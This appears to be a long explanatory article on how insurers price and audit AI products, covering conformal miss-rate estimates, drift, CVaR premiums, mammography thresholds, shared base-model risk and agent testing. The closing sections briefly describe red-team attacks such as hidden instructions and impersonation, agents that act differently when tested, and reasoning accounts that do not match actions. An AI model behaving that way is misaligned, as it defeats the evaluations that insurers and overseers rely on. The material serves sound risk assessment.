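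Suppose the vendor keeps nine sales out of training and compares the model's valuations with the prices. Ignoring direction, the errors from smallest to largest are $4,000, $7,000, $11,000, $14,000, $18,000, $23,000, $27,000, $38,000 and $62,000. The model then values a tenth house at $300,000. If the ten houses are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has a 7 in 10 chance of being no larger than the seventh error, $27,000, which gives a 70% range of $273,000 to $327,000. For a 90% range, the vendor must use the ninth error, and the range widens to between $238,000 and $362,000.

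This argument works for any model and any distribution of errors, though a bad model gets wide ranges. But the probability is an average over all houses, so 90% ranges may contain the prices of nearly all suburban houses and miss the prices of many rural ones.

The same idea can help a vendor tune a detector. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe an extension for setting a model's threshold so that the expected share of missed cases stays below a target. A fraud vendor could use it to target a 98% detection rate, but would have to accept however many false alarms that threshold produced.

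### From a guaranteed range to a miss rate

The insurer has the reverse problem, because the guarantee fixes the range and the insurer needs the probability of a miss. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Munich Re and Oxford, therefore uses conformal prediction in reverse. For each new house, the method finds the widest conformal range that fits inside the guaranteed range and takes the miss rate of that conformal range. It then averages these miss rates over all the new houses.

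With the nine errors above and a guarantee of 10% either side of the valuation, three new houses would work out like this:

| Valuation | Guaranteed range | Widest conformal range that fits | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $180,000 to $220,000 | ± $18,000 (fifth error) | 50% |
| $300,000 | $270,000 to $330,000 | ± $27,000 (seventh error) | 30% |
| $500,000 | $450,000 to $550,000 | ± $38,000 (eighth error) | 20% |

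The average is 33%, so the estimated P10 is 67%. P10 measures the 10% from the sale price, which shifts the guaranteed ranges slightly but doesn't change the miss rates here. The insurer needs sale prices for the original nine houses, but only the model's inputs for the new ones.

If the tolerance is the same for every house, all the implied miss rates are equal, so no averaging is needed. The estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of errors in the record that exceed the tolerance and n is the number of sales. With a tolerance of $30,000, two of the nine errors are too large, so the estimate is 3/10, or 30%. Simple counting would give 2/9, or 22%. A shortened formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the extra 1 in the numerator and gives 20%, which is too low, though the difference hardly matters with thousands of sales.

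### What the theorem guarantees

Singh and colleagues present a theorem that the estimate is conservative, meaning that on average it is no lower than the true miss rate. The theorem requires exchangeable data, or a change in the inputs that the insurer can correct for, and the errors must come from cases the vendor did not use to train the model. The result is easy to verify when the tolerance is fixed and the data are exchangeable. If the true miss rate is p, a record of n sales contains np misses on average, so the average estimate is (np + 1)/(n + 1), which is higher than p by (1 − p)/(n + 1).

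The words "on average" matter to an insurer. If none of 149 sales falls outside the tolerance, the estimate is 1/150, or 0.7%, and the 95% upper bound is 2%. If the true miss rate were 2%, about one in five records of this length would produce an estimate below 2%. The conformal estimate is a slightly pessimistic best guess, so an insurer that wants protection against a lucky record still needs the upper bound.

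The theorem is also supposed to cover tolerances that vary from house to house, but it can fail in that case. Suppose half the houses are worth $200,000 and the model is always off by $40,000 on them, while the other half are worth $500,000 and the model is always off by $10,000. With a 10% tolerance, the model misses on every cheap house and no expensive ones, so the true miss rate is 50%. But the method compares each house's tolerance with the errors on all houses. It gives the cheap houses a miss rate of about 50%, because half of all errors exceed $20,000, and the expensive houses a miss rate of about zero. The average is about 25%, half the true figure. The error is in the proof, which applies the average miss rate to every house. For a guarantee like P10, recording the errors as percentages fixes the problem, because a single tolerance then applies to every house.

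Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could measure the true rate accurately. They fitted four kinds of model to datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases and repeated each experiment 100 times. The average estimate was conservative for every model and every size of dataset. Setting aside one batch of data to measure the errors, as in the example above, gave estimates that varied a lot between repetitions. A variant called jackknife+, which refits the model many times with one case left out, was steadier and closer to the truth. For jackknife+, though, the theorem guarantees only that the true miss rate is at most twice the average estimate. The results were similar with a tolerance of 17.5% of the prediction, but the random noise in the simulation had the same spread for every case, which is unlikely to be true of real house prices.

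### Classification and later research

Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, adapt the method to models that choose among categories. Such a model gives each category a probability and answers with the most probable one. For each image in a labelled set, the researchers add up the probabilities from the top category down to the correct one. This sum, the image's score, is large when the model ranked the correct category low. If the model gives its answer for a new image a probability of 0.7, and 1,500 of 2,000 labelled images have scores below 0.7, the estimated chance of an error is about 25%.

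They compared the conformal method with standard ways of correcting a model's stated confidence, using five collections of images. The conformal method generally did best on the three collections with 10 to 102 categories. On the two with the most categories, it overestimated the error rate, and histogram binning, which groups predictions by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group, was more accurate. Isotonic regression, a more flexible version of binning, was often accurate but usually underestimated the error rate. An insurer would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, although a careful vendor might then pay too much.

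The conformal estimates also changed little when Ghandwani and colleagues used a smaller labelled set, which should help vendors with short records. The researchers have no proof that their version is conservative, but it was in nearly all their experiments.

The group has since studied errors that several models share. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained different kinds of model on the same California housing data and found that the models' errors were all positively correlated, with correlations above 0.7 for some pairs. So different vendors' models may fail together even if they share only training data. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, adjusted the ranges so that they don't depend on a protected attribute such as race but still contain the true value with the promised probability.

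Michael von Gablenz, who now heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in the company's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that Munich Re uses this research to develop its pricing and underwriting. His statement doesn't establish how much any particular policy depends on the research. For many guarantees, a simple count of errors, with an upper bound on the error rate, would give an insurer most of what it needs.

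### When the inputs change

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. If a lender's model predicts sale prices from the size and location of houses, covariate shift occurs when the lender has a different mix of houses. Concept drift is a change in the distribution of outcomes for a given input, such as when houses of the same size and location start to sell for different prices.

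An insurer can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a record contains 800 suburban sales with 48 misses and 200 rural sales with 52 misses. The total is 100 misses in 1,000 sales, or a P10 of 90%. But the vendor's new customer lends on equal numbers of suburban and rural houses. The insurer weights each suburban sale by 0.625 and each rural sale by 2.5, so that each group counts as 500 sales. The weighted number of misses is 30 + 130 = 160 in 1,000, so the estimated P10 for this customer is 84%.

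The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 rural sales. It is about as precise as an estimate from 640 unweighted sales. If the record had contained no rural sales, no weights could have helped, which is why the theorem excludes new inputs of a kind that could never have appeared in the old data.

Singh and colleagues simulated covariate shifts of increasing strength. Under strong shifts, the unweighted estimates were too low on average, while the weighted ones remained conservative but varied widely. The researchers assumed they knew the correct weights, but an insurer would have to estimate them, usually by training a second model to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

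Estimating the weights is much harder for text because there are so many possible prompts. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and estimate the weights from those numbers. They also limit the influence of extreme weights, which could otherwise produce a set containing every possible answer. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, their sets contained the right answer at close to the promised rate more reliably than sets from standard conformal prediction did.

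### When the outcomes change

Weights can't correct for concept drift. Suppose a valuation model's errors on ten houses, as percentages of the sale price, are −9, −6, −4, −2, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. All are within 10%, so P10 is 100%. Then prices fall by 8% before the vendor retrains the model. If the same ten houses came up for sale, the model would give them the same values as before, so a house it had valued correctly would now be overvalued by 8.7%. The last four errors would grow to between 12% and 18.5%, and P10 would drop to 60%.

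The inputs are identical, so every weight is 1 and the conformal estimate of the miss rate remains 1/11, or 9%, while the true rate is 40%. All the new misses are overvaluations, the kind that costs a lender money. A model that uses recent local sales as an input would partly adjust, but sales take weeks to complete and reach the records. According to Bärnreuther, Zillow lost more than $300 million because its model kept overvaluing houses after prices had dropped.

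Munich Re insured a fraud model that was affected by a change of this kind. The model treated short-notice hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. When Covid lockdowns came, ordinary customers began to make such bookings, and the model flagged more honest transactions and missed more fraud. Short-notice bookings had become both more common (covariate shift) and a weaker sign of fraud (concept drift). The vendor couldn't retrain the model fast enough, and Munich Re had several small losses, though Bärnreuther still called it a great model.

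Nobody could have predicted this by analyzing the model's record before 2020. Munich Re's policies run for one year, which limits how long the company is committed to an outdated estimate. Its reviewers also look at how quickly a vendor would notice a change, retrain the model and put the new version into use. If the vendor's market is volatile, an insurer may learn more from checking this than from reviewing more of the model's old predictions.

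### New products and open-ended text

A new product has no record to estimate from. Its vendor can build one by running the model alongside a customer's existing process, without acting on the predictions, until enough outcomes are known. This works well for card fraud but badly for a product whose failures are rare or take years to discover.

Frequent retraining causes a similar problem, since each new version is in a sense a new product. If a bank has 1,000 frauds a year and the vendor retrains its detector every quarter, each version is tested on only about 250 frauds. Even if a version catches all of them, that supports a claimed detection rate of only 98.8%. The vendor can test the new version on older frauds that it didn't use for training, but those are less like future ones.

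When a model generates open-ended text, there is often no single correct answer to compare with its output. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore requires the vendor to test the model on one specified task, restrict the questions the model accepts, and define precisely what counts as a hallucination. The test questions must cover the whole range of permitted inputs or be a representative sample of it. Business Insurance's *AI risks measurable, often insurable* (2024) reports that Berger described the method in simpler terms at a conference that year: collect a set of questions and answers, and determine how many of the answers are hallucinations.

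Once graders have marked each answer right or wrong, the arithmetic for fraud also applies to a model's errors. But graders make mistakes. If 30 of 1,000 answers are false and the graders notice only 20 of them, the measured rate is 2% instead of 3%, and a larger sample won't correct the underestimate. Munich Re warns in its paper that some hallucinations may not be discovered until later.

A text product's record can also become outdated overnight if the supplier of its base model updates that model. Munich Re's paper suggests then pausing the cover or changing the guaranteed threshold or the price. A customer who relies on such a guarantee should find out whether its terms allow the vendor to suspend it, because the protection could disappear just when the model gets worse.

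## From error rates to a premium

An insurer that knows a model's error rate still has to work out what the errors will cost. Suppose two fraud detectors each make 100 mistakes a year, and that a missed fraud costs $2,000 and a blocked honest payment costs $20. The first detector misses 90 frauds and blocks 10 honest payments, so its mistakes cost $180,200 a year. The second misses 10 frauds and blocks 90 honest payments, so its mistakes cost $21,800.

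The premium has to be higher than the average payout because the insurer also needs capital to pay claims in a bad year, and the investors who supply that capital expect a return. If two policies have the same average payout, the one with the worse bad years costs more to provide.

### CVaR and the premium formula

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose an insurer considers 100 equally likely years for one policy. The insurer pays nothing in 80 of them and $200,000 in each of 15. In the worst five it pays $400,000, $500,000, $600,000, $1 million and $2 million. The average loss over all 100 years is $75,000. The CVaR at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst five years, which is $900,000.

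Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, build a premium from these two numbers. In the paper's current revision, the formula is

Π = (1 + μ) · E[C] + r · (CVaR[C] − E[C])

C is what the insurer pays in a year after applying the policy's limits, and E[C] is its average. The loading μ covers administration and profit. The last term is the cost of holding capital to cover bad years, at a yearly rate r. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki set μ at 15% and r at 6%, the rate in the EU's Solvency II rules for insurers.

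For the policy above, the first term is 1.15 × $75,000 = $86,250 and the second is 6% of $825,000, or $49,500, so the premium is $135,750. A steadier policy with the same average payout and a CVaR of $100,000 would cost $87,750.

The result is very sensitive to r. If a more cautious insurer applied the full loading to the tail by setting r at 1.15, the first policy would cost $1,035,000. Other versions of the formula change the result less. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, charge for the whole CVaR instead of its excess over the average, which gives $140,250 at the same rates.

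Limits reduce C and therefore both terms. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 million per claim and $3 million per year, and the vendor faces claims of $1.6 million, $900,000, $800,000 and $700,000. The insurer counts the first claim as $1 million, which makes the total $3.4 million, and pays $3 million because of the annual limit.

### Two ways to use the same mammography model

A model that reads mammograms gives each one a score, and the system flags every mammogram that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms. The vendor can change the threshold without retraining the model, so the same model can be cheap or expensive to insure.

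The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let K be the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed cancer. If a woman has cancer with probability p, flagging her costs (1 − p)K on average and not flagging her costs pL. Flagging is cheaper when p is above K/(K + L). A vendor that maximizes accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, so its system flags a woman only when p is above 50%.

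Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply this to screening, which covers women without symptoms, and to diagnosis, which covers women with symptoms or an abnormal screening result. Such systems have no litigation history, so the researchers built 1,000 cost scenarios for each setting, mostly from malpractice statistics, and repeated this 100 times. They assume that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, which averages about $608,000 in screening and $1.26 million in diagnosis. A missed cancer therefore costs about $12,000 on average in screening and $25,000 in diagnosis.

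On average, a missed cancer costs about ten times as much as a false alarm in both screening and diagnosis, so a vendor that minimizes its average loss should flag women whose cancer probability is above about 9%. In the worst 5% of scenarios, a missed cancer costs 82 times as much as a false alarm in screening and 44 times as much in diagnosis. To minimize CVaR, its average loss in those scenarios, the vendor should flag women whose probability is above 1.2% in screening and 2.2% in diagnosis.

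| | Screening | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations per year | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of women with cancer | 0.8% | 15% |
| Chance that the model scores a woman with cancer above one without | 85% | 90% |
| Follow-up cost of a false alarm | $1,191 | $2,516 |
| **Threshold with the highest accuracy** | | |
| Women flagged / cancers found | 0.01% / 1% | 11.85% / 61% |
| CVaR above the minimum | 77% | 297% |
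| **Threshold with the lowest average loss** | | |
| Women flagged / cancers found | 0.8% / 16% | 36.8% / 86% |
| CVaR above the minimum | 51% | 74% |
| **Threshold with the lowest CVaR** | | |
| Women flagged / cancers found | 15.9% / 67% | 71.0% / 98% |
| Average yearly loss | $10.9 million | $8.9 million |
| CVaR | $22.0 million | $10.0 million |

The 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because no screening program would use the most accurate threshold. That threshold flags about five women out of 50,000, since a system that flags almost nobody is right about the 99.2% who are healthy. US radiologists recall 11.6% of women and find 87% of cancers, so a vendor that copied their recall rate would already be fairly close to the threshold with the lowest CVaR. The 297% figure for diagnosis is more informative, since a careless vendor might conceivably deploy a model that finds 61%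 of cancers.

The direction of the result held when the researchers varied their inputs one at a time. The most accurate threshold always had a CVaR at least 18% above the minimum. The best threshold is much less certain. In screening, the share of women it flagged ranged from 3% to 30% across the input values that the researchers considered supported by evidence.

### A policy that dictates the threshold

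Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that an insurer cover the vendor only if its system runs at the threshold with the lowest CVaR. They estimate what this policy is worth to three kinds of vendor, each of which previously used one of the thresholds in the table. The values are percentages of the minimum CVaR:

| Vendor's previous threshold | Screening | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest CVaR | +8.3% | +6.6% |
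| Lowest average loss | −4.2% | +8.8% |
| Highest accuracy | +5.7% | +105.3% |

A vendor that already uses the required threshold gains only from the insurance. In diagnosis, the vendor that had maximized accuracy gains about $10.5 million a year, nearly all of it from changing the threshold.

Only the vendor that had minimized its average loss in screening ends up worse off, by just under $1 million a year. The new threshold causes thousands of extra false alarms, which raise its average yearly loss by about $6.4 million, from $4.5 million to $10.9 million. Its CVaR falls from about $33 million to $22 million, which saves $3.6 million a year in the cost of capital, and the insurance is worth another $1.8 million. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki suggest that insurers give such vendors some freedom, for example by making the premium depend on the threshold.

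These gains and losses depend on an assumption about capital. The researchers assume that an uninsured vendor holds capital equal to four times its CVaR, at a cost of 8% a year, and that insurance reduces the multiple to 3.2. No rule requires AI vendors to hold this capital, so the researchers borrowed the multiples from bank regulation. With these numbers, even a policy with limits close to zero would be worth 6.4% of CVaR, almost as much as the 6.6% they find for real cover in diagnosis. If insurance didn't reduce the multiple, real cover would be worth 2.7% in screening and 0.4% in diagnosis.

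The cover is also small compared with the risk. The limits are $1 million per claim and $3 million per year, which are common for an individual US physician. The CVaR in screening is $22 million, so the vendor bears most of that loss.

The gain from changing the threshold depends on how often patients sue successfully. If only 0.5% of missed cancers in diagnosis led to a paid claim, the vendor that had maximized accuracy would lose 8.8% from the change instead of gaining 105.3%. An insurer that required a threshold based on the 2% figure could then make its customer worse off while believing it had made the product safer.

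The study also considers paying radiologists to review the model's output, and assumes that reviewing every examination would halve the losses. If the vendor counts only the saving on its premium, it should have radiologists review 33% of screening examinations and 46% of diagnostic ones. If it also counts the losses and capital costs it bears itself, it should have them review every examination. A premium discount alone is therefore a weak incentive to check the model's work when the policy covers only a small part of the loss.

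### Can the insurer enforce the threshold?

Under the proposed contract, the insurer must know which threshold the system uses. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki argue that checking the threshold is much easier than monitoring a doctor, since it is a single number in the software's configuration. The insurer can require a signed configuration and a log of every score with the threshold in force, and audit both periodically or after a claim. The policy would exclude claims from any decision made at a different threshold. The researchers acknowledge that assuming enforceability is a simplification, and that imperfect enforcement, hidden information and adverse selection would reduce the value they calculate.

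Logging the threshold is easy, but the log is of little use unless the model keeps scoring mammograms the same way. Suppose the required threshold is 0.29 and the vendor installs a new version of the model that scores every mammogram 0.05 lower. A mammogram that used to score 0.32 would now score 0.27, and the system would no longer flag it, even though the log would show the correct threshold. The insurer would therefore also have to approve each version of the model. It could also cheaply monitor the share of women flagged. If that share fell from 71% to 60%, either the patients or the scores would have changed, and the insurer could ask the vendor which.

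The hospital can make the requirement ineffective without changing the software if its staff dismiss flags. At the required threshold, about 97% of the flags in screening and 79% of those in diagnosis are false alarms, and staff who notice this may start to dismiss them. The study assumes that each flag leads to follow-up care.

The study also treats the vendor and the hospital as a single decision-maker that pays for both follow-up care and claims. In practice, the vendor may pay only the claims. A false alarm in screening costs about $15 in expected claims and a missed cancer about $12,000, so such a vendor would want to flag any woman whose cancer probability is above roughly 0.1%. The hospital or the patient's health plan would pay for the extra follow-up, so the hospital would prefer a higher threshold, and the insurer would have to monitor both the vendor and the hospital.

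### How long the price stays valid

The formula prices a model as it is when the policy starts. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that drift then gradually reduces the model's ability to tell patients apart, and that retraining at each renewal restores it. Renewing too often wastes money on retraining and paperwork, while renewing too rarely lets unpriced risk build up for the vendor.

In the simplest case, the yearly cost of the extra risk grows at a constant rate s, and each renewal costs A. Renewing every T years then costs A/T + sT/2 per year on average, which is lowest at T = √(2A/s). If a renewal costs $50,000 and the yearly cost of the extra risk grows by $25,000 each year, the best interval is two years, at an average cost of $50,000 a year. Renewing every year or every four years would average $62,500 a year.

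For the mammography model, the researchers assume that a renewal costs 5% of the initial CVaR:

| | Screening | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift (10% a year), threshold unchanged | 25.4 months | 32.0 months |
| Slow drift, threshold readjusted | 25.6 months | 46.5 months |
| Fast drift (60% a year), threshold unchanged | 11.5 months | 25.4 months |
| Fast drift, threshold readjusted | 11.5 months | No renewal |

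Readjusting the threshold never brings CVaR back to its original level. The "no renewal" result is an artifact of the mathematical model used for diagnosis, which limits how far accuracy can fall. After three years of fast drift, the screening model would be only slightly better than chance, and there is no obvious reason why a diagnostic model would do better. Munich Re's one-year policies are about the right length for fast drift in screening and shorter than necessary in the other cases.

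### When many policies depend on one model

The formula so far covers only one policy. For an insurer with many policies, the price also has to reflect the risk that a base model shared by the insured products fails for all of them at once.

Suppose N vendors build on the same base model, which fails in a given year with probability q. The expected loss per policy is s in a year when it fails and d in any other year. Apart from the shared failure, the vendors' losses are independent. The variance of the average loss per policy is then

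v/N + q(1 − q)(s − d)²

where v is the variance of one policy's loss within a given type of year, averaged over the two types. The first term comes from each vendor's own good or bad luck, and it shrinks as the insurer adds policies. The second comes from the possibility that the average for all policies moves from d to s at once. It doesn't contain N, so adding policies can't reduce it. Xu and colleagues give the same limit for insurers of AI agents.

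For example, suppose the base model fails one year in 100, and each vendor has a 2% chance of a $1 million loss in an ordinary year and a 50% chance in a year when the model fails. The average loss per policy is then $20,000 in an ordinary year (d), $500,000 in a failure year (s), and $24,800 over all years. The table compares the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of these losses with that of independent losses of the same average size.

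| | Independent losses | Shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per policy, 1 policy | $155,500 | $155,500 |
| Standard deviation per policy, 500 policies | $7,000 | $48,200 |
| Standard deviation per policy, 50,000 policies | $700 | $47,800 |
| Premium in a very large portfolio, CVaR of the worst 5% of years | $28,500 | $34,000 |
| Premium in a very large portfolio, CVaR of the worst 1% of years | $28,500 | $57,000 |

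These premiums use the same loading and capital rate as before, but the formula now covers the whole portfolio. With independent losses, the average payout in a very large portfolio hardly varies, so the insurer adds almost nothing for bad years. With a shared model, the charge for bad years depends on how many years the insurer counts as bad. The worst 5% of years are mostly ordinary ones, which dilute the effect of a once-a-century failure. An insurer that counts only the worst 1% charges twice as much as it would for independent losses.

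If the insurer instead applied the formula to each policy separately, it would charge $56,800 in both cases, because one policy's payouts have the same distribution whether or not other vendors fail at the same time. That premium would be far too high for independent losses in a large portfolio, so a competitor could undercut the insurer. To price the shared failure properly, an insurer has to know which base models its other customers use.

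An insurer that charges the right premium can still face claims far larger than its annual premium income. With 500 policies at $57,000 each, it collects $28.5 million a year but should expect to pay $250 million when the base model fails. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers must combine accurate pricing with limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop.

### What the loss data contain

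To set a premium from past claims, an insurer needs the number of policies in force, the number of claims and the size of each claim. Most public data on AI failures are counts of incidents, usually taken from news reports, and include none of these figures.

Two widely cited counts of AI incidents both rose by a factor of about 2.5 from 2023 to 2025, though their totals differ. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. The Stanford AI Index counted 149, 233 and 362 for the same years, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* describes such figures as severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to report failures. Neither count shows whether AI became more dangerous, because the number of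 AI systems in use also grew.

An October 2026 study covered 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports that companies deploying AI, the main customers for much of the new insurance, "barely register" in the data. An insurer therefore can't use the study to price the risk that a bank's fraud detector or a shop's chatbot will fail. Few recorded losses could mean that the risk is low or that companies settle such failures privately.

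Lawsuits are a poor record of inaccurate products. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found that 26% of recorded AI incidents concern system safety, failures and limitations, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. If a valuation model misses its guaranteed threshold and the vendor compensates the lender, the failure will not appear in a court opinion.

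Existing lawsuits over AI are often about something other than its errors. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with patent and copyright claims each making up about 11%. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that the largest copyright settlement in history is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 over its use of books. Measuring the error rates of Anthropic's models would not have helped an insurer predict that loss.

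Insurers' own claims files are more useful, but most insurers don't yet label AI losses in them. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports few confirmed AI losses and a large grey area of cases where AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Hinton reports that AI isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in Allianz's claims data, although the insurer is following individual AI claims worth millions of euros. In one case, a truck's driver-assistance system allegedly failed to detect a vehicle in the truck's blind spot. Allianz thinks a case like that could cost the industry about $100 million.

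In another case Allianz describes, a cyber-related outage took down a retailer's supply chain platform. The retailer relied on the platform's AI for forecasting and warehouse work, and its staff had to go back to paper. Allianz attributes more of the loss to the dependence on AI than to the outage itself. A performance test would not have revealed this risk, since the AI had been working correctly.

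Other insurers have data on narrower questions. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims from more than 110,000 cyber policyholders to examine how AI affects cyber risk, mainly through attacks. Underwriters of lawyers' liability insurance report rising losses as law firms adopt AI (Snape, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, 2026).

Specialist AI insurers should have the most relevant experience. Munich Re, for example, describes small losses on a fraud model during the Covid lockdowns, but an outsider can't calculate a loss rate from such an account without the number of policies and the total premiums. Xu and colleagues state that histories of closed claims do not yet exist for AI agents, so they tested their pricing method on simulated customers and expert judgments.

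### How much a premium reveals about a product

Suppose an insurer has covered 200 vendors for a year without a single claim. By the same arithmetic as for missed frauds, the insurer can conclude only that the yearly claim rate is below 1.5%. If a typical claim costs $1 million, the expected yearly payout per vendor could be anywhere from almost nothing to $15,000. The insurer would need about 600 vendor-years without a claim to support a rate below 0.5%, and more if the vendors share a base model.

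By the time an insurer had collected enough claims to set a price, the products would have changed. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so prices based on past claims will always be out of date. They recommend using scores from performance tests instead. Armilla also describes claims history as backward-looking, and bases its prices on a technical evaluation and on trends in litigation, regulation and contracts.

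Relying on test scores is probably the best an insurer can do at the moment, but the scores replace only the record of errors. The insurer also has to estimate how many errors lead to claims and what the claims cost. It can draw on decades of malpractice cases for mammography, but may have to guess for an AI customer-service agent.

An insurer's guess about how many errors lead to claims can easily matter more than the product's quality. Suppose two vendors' models each make 100,000 decisions a year, with error rates of 1% and 2%. The first vendor's insurer assumes that one error in 250 leads to a $50,000 claim, and the second's assumes one in 1,000. The expected annual payouts are $200,000 for the more accurate model and $100,000 for the less accurate one.

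The charge for bad years can distort the comparison just as much. In the screening example, the premium is about $1.3 million when the insurer charges 6% for the tail. If the insurer applied the full loading to the tail instead, the premium for the same mammography model would be about $3.1 million, more than the $3 million the policy could pay.

A customer therefore learns little from comparing the premiums of vendors with different insurers. A comparison is more useful if one insurer has quoted for both vendors, for the same use and limits, because its guesses about claims then affect both prices in roughly the same way. It is also more useful for a performance guarantee than for liability cover, because the payout under a guarantee depends directly on the measured error rate. Even then, the customer would learn more from the error rate the insurer assumed than from the premium, and could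 reasonably ask the vendor to disclose that rate.

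## Testing and auditing AI agents before cover is given

Before anyone can calculate an AI agent's error rate, someone has to decide what counts as an error. This is easier for a fraud detector, which gives one answer per transaction that usually turns out later to be clearly right or wrong. An agent that handles complaints might look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund and write to the customer. It could get all of this right but promise the wrong delivery date, or it could reach the right result after opening another customer's file.

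Even with an agreed error rate, an insurer would know little about its losses, because they also depend on where the agent is used. Xu and colleagues note that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it migrates a software company's live data, and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. The error rate also becomes outdated whenever the vendor gives the agent a new tool, prompt or permission.

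Underwriters can instead ask how much damage the agent could do and how easily it goes wrong. In July 2026, the company AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The paper lists measures of potential damage, including the largest transaction the agent can make, how fast it can make transactions, and how long people would take to notice and reverse an error. If an agent can issue at most 60 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and staff would notice a fault within eight hours, it could lose at most $96,000 before then. Lowering the refund cap to $50 reduces this to $24,000 without making the agent more accurate.

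### What each check can show

The cheapest check is a questionnaire. Klaimee, a start-up that insures agents, asks 30 questions about governance, scans public data about the agent and tests its behavior, all in under 24 hours. Questions can cover things that no test of the agent would reveal, such as whether anybody reads the alerts at night. But the answers come from the applicant, who may be wrong about its own system. For example, an applicant may say that refunds have a cap when the cap is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, which the agent might ignore, rather than a limit in the payment system.

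A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run, so an insurer can use it to compare base models at little cost. Xu and colleagues note that the usual agent benchmarks record whether an agent completed a task, but not the value of what it put at risk. The applicant's agent also has its own prompts, tools and permissions, and AIUC told the FSB that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control.

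A performance evaluation avoids this problem by running the applicant's own configuration on the kind of work it will do. If the refund agent handles 300 representative requests without a mistake, the arithmetic for missed frauds puts its error rate below about 1%. The evaluator should also repeat tasks, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Trout and colleagues consider such inconsistency a growing concern, since agents' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability.

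Few of those 300 requests would come from people trying to cheat the agent, so red-team testers imitate them. They might hide an instruction in a complaint, pretend to be a manager, or ask for the same forbidden refund in forty different ways. An insurer can't convert their success rate into a number of claims, because the testers choose the attacks and nobody knows how many real ones to expect. If 1% of attacks succeed, 1,000 attacks a year would produce about ten successes, and 100,000 would produce about 1,000. An attacker who tries 100 different attacks would have a 63% chance of finding one that works, if the attempts are independent, and could then reuse it. Red-team results are probably more useful for finding weaknesses and comparing agents than for predicting losses, though comparisons can mislead if an agent detects the test and behaves differently.

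AI agents can fail even when nobody is attacking them. In fault-injection testing, also called chaos testing, engineers deliberately cause faults in the systems around the agent. For example, they might make the payment system report an error after a refund has gone through. A badly designed agent would try again and pay the refund twice. The test shows how the agent copes with the faults the engineers thought of, but not how often those faults will happen.

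Monitoring is the only check that covers the agent's real work, including attacks and faults that testers didn't anticipate. It depends on good logs. AIUC recommends recording what the agent retrieved, which tools it called with what results, and who approved its actions. It advises against relying on the model's account of its reasoning, which may not match what the model did. Monitoring can't help much before an agent starts work, though, and an alert about a refund may arrive after the money has been sent.

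Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about an applicant's safeguards and governance, then conduct or require performance evaluations, red teaming and, where it applies, chaos testing. They also suggest that insurers help policyholders fix what the tests find.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, combines several of these checks. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide on ElevenLabs' website, Limebear counts 130 detailed controls beneath them. Half are mandatory, and the rest are optional, depending on what the agent does.

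Most of the requirements are for a safeguard, a policy or a record. For example, a company must limit the data its agent can reach and have a plan for hallucinations that cost customers money. Only six require outsiders to test the agent. The tests cover resistance to attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's scope, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations and tool calls, and each must take place at least every three months. None of the six mentions fault injection.

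AIUC's response to the FSB uses the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The company being assessed first shows the settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use, the transaction limits, and the records of past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The test report should record the pass criteria, the findings, the fixes and the retest results.

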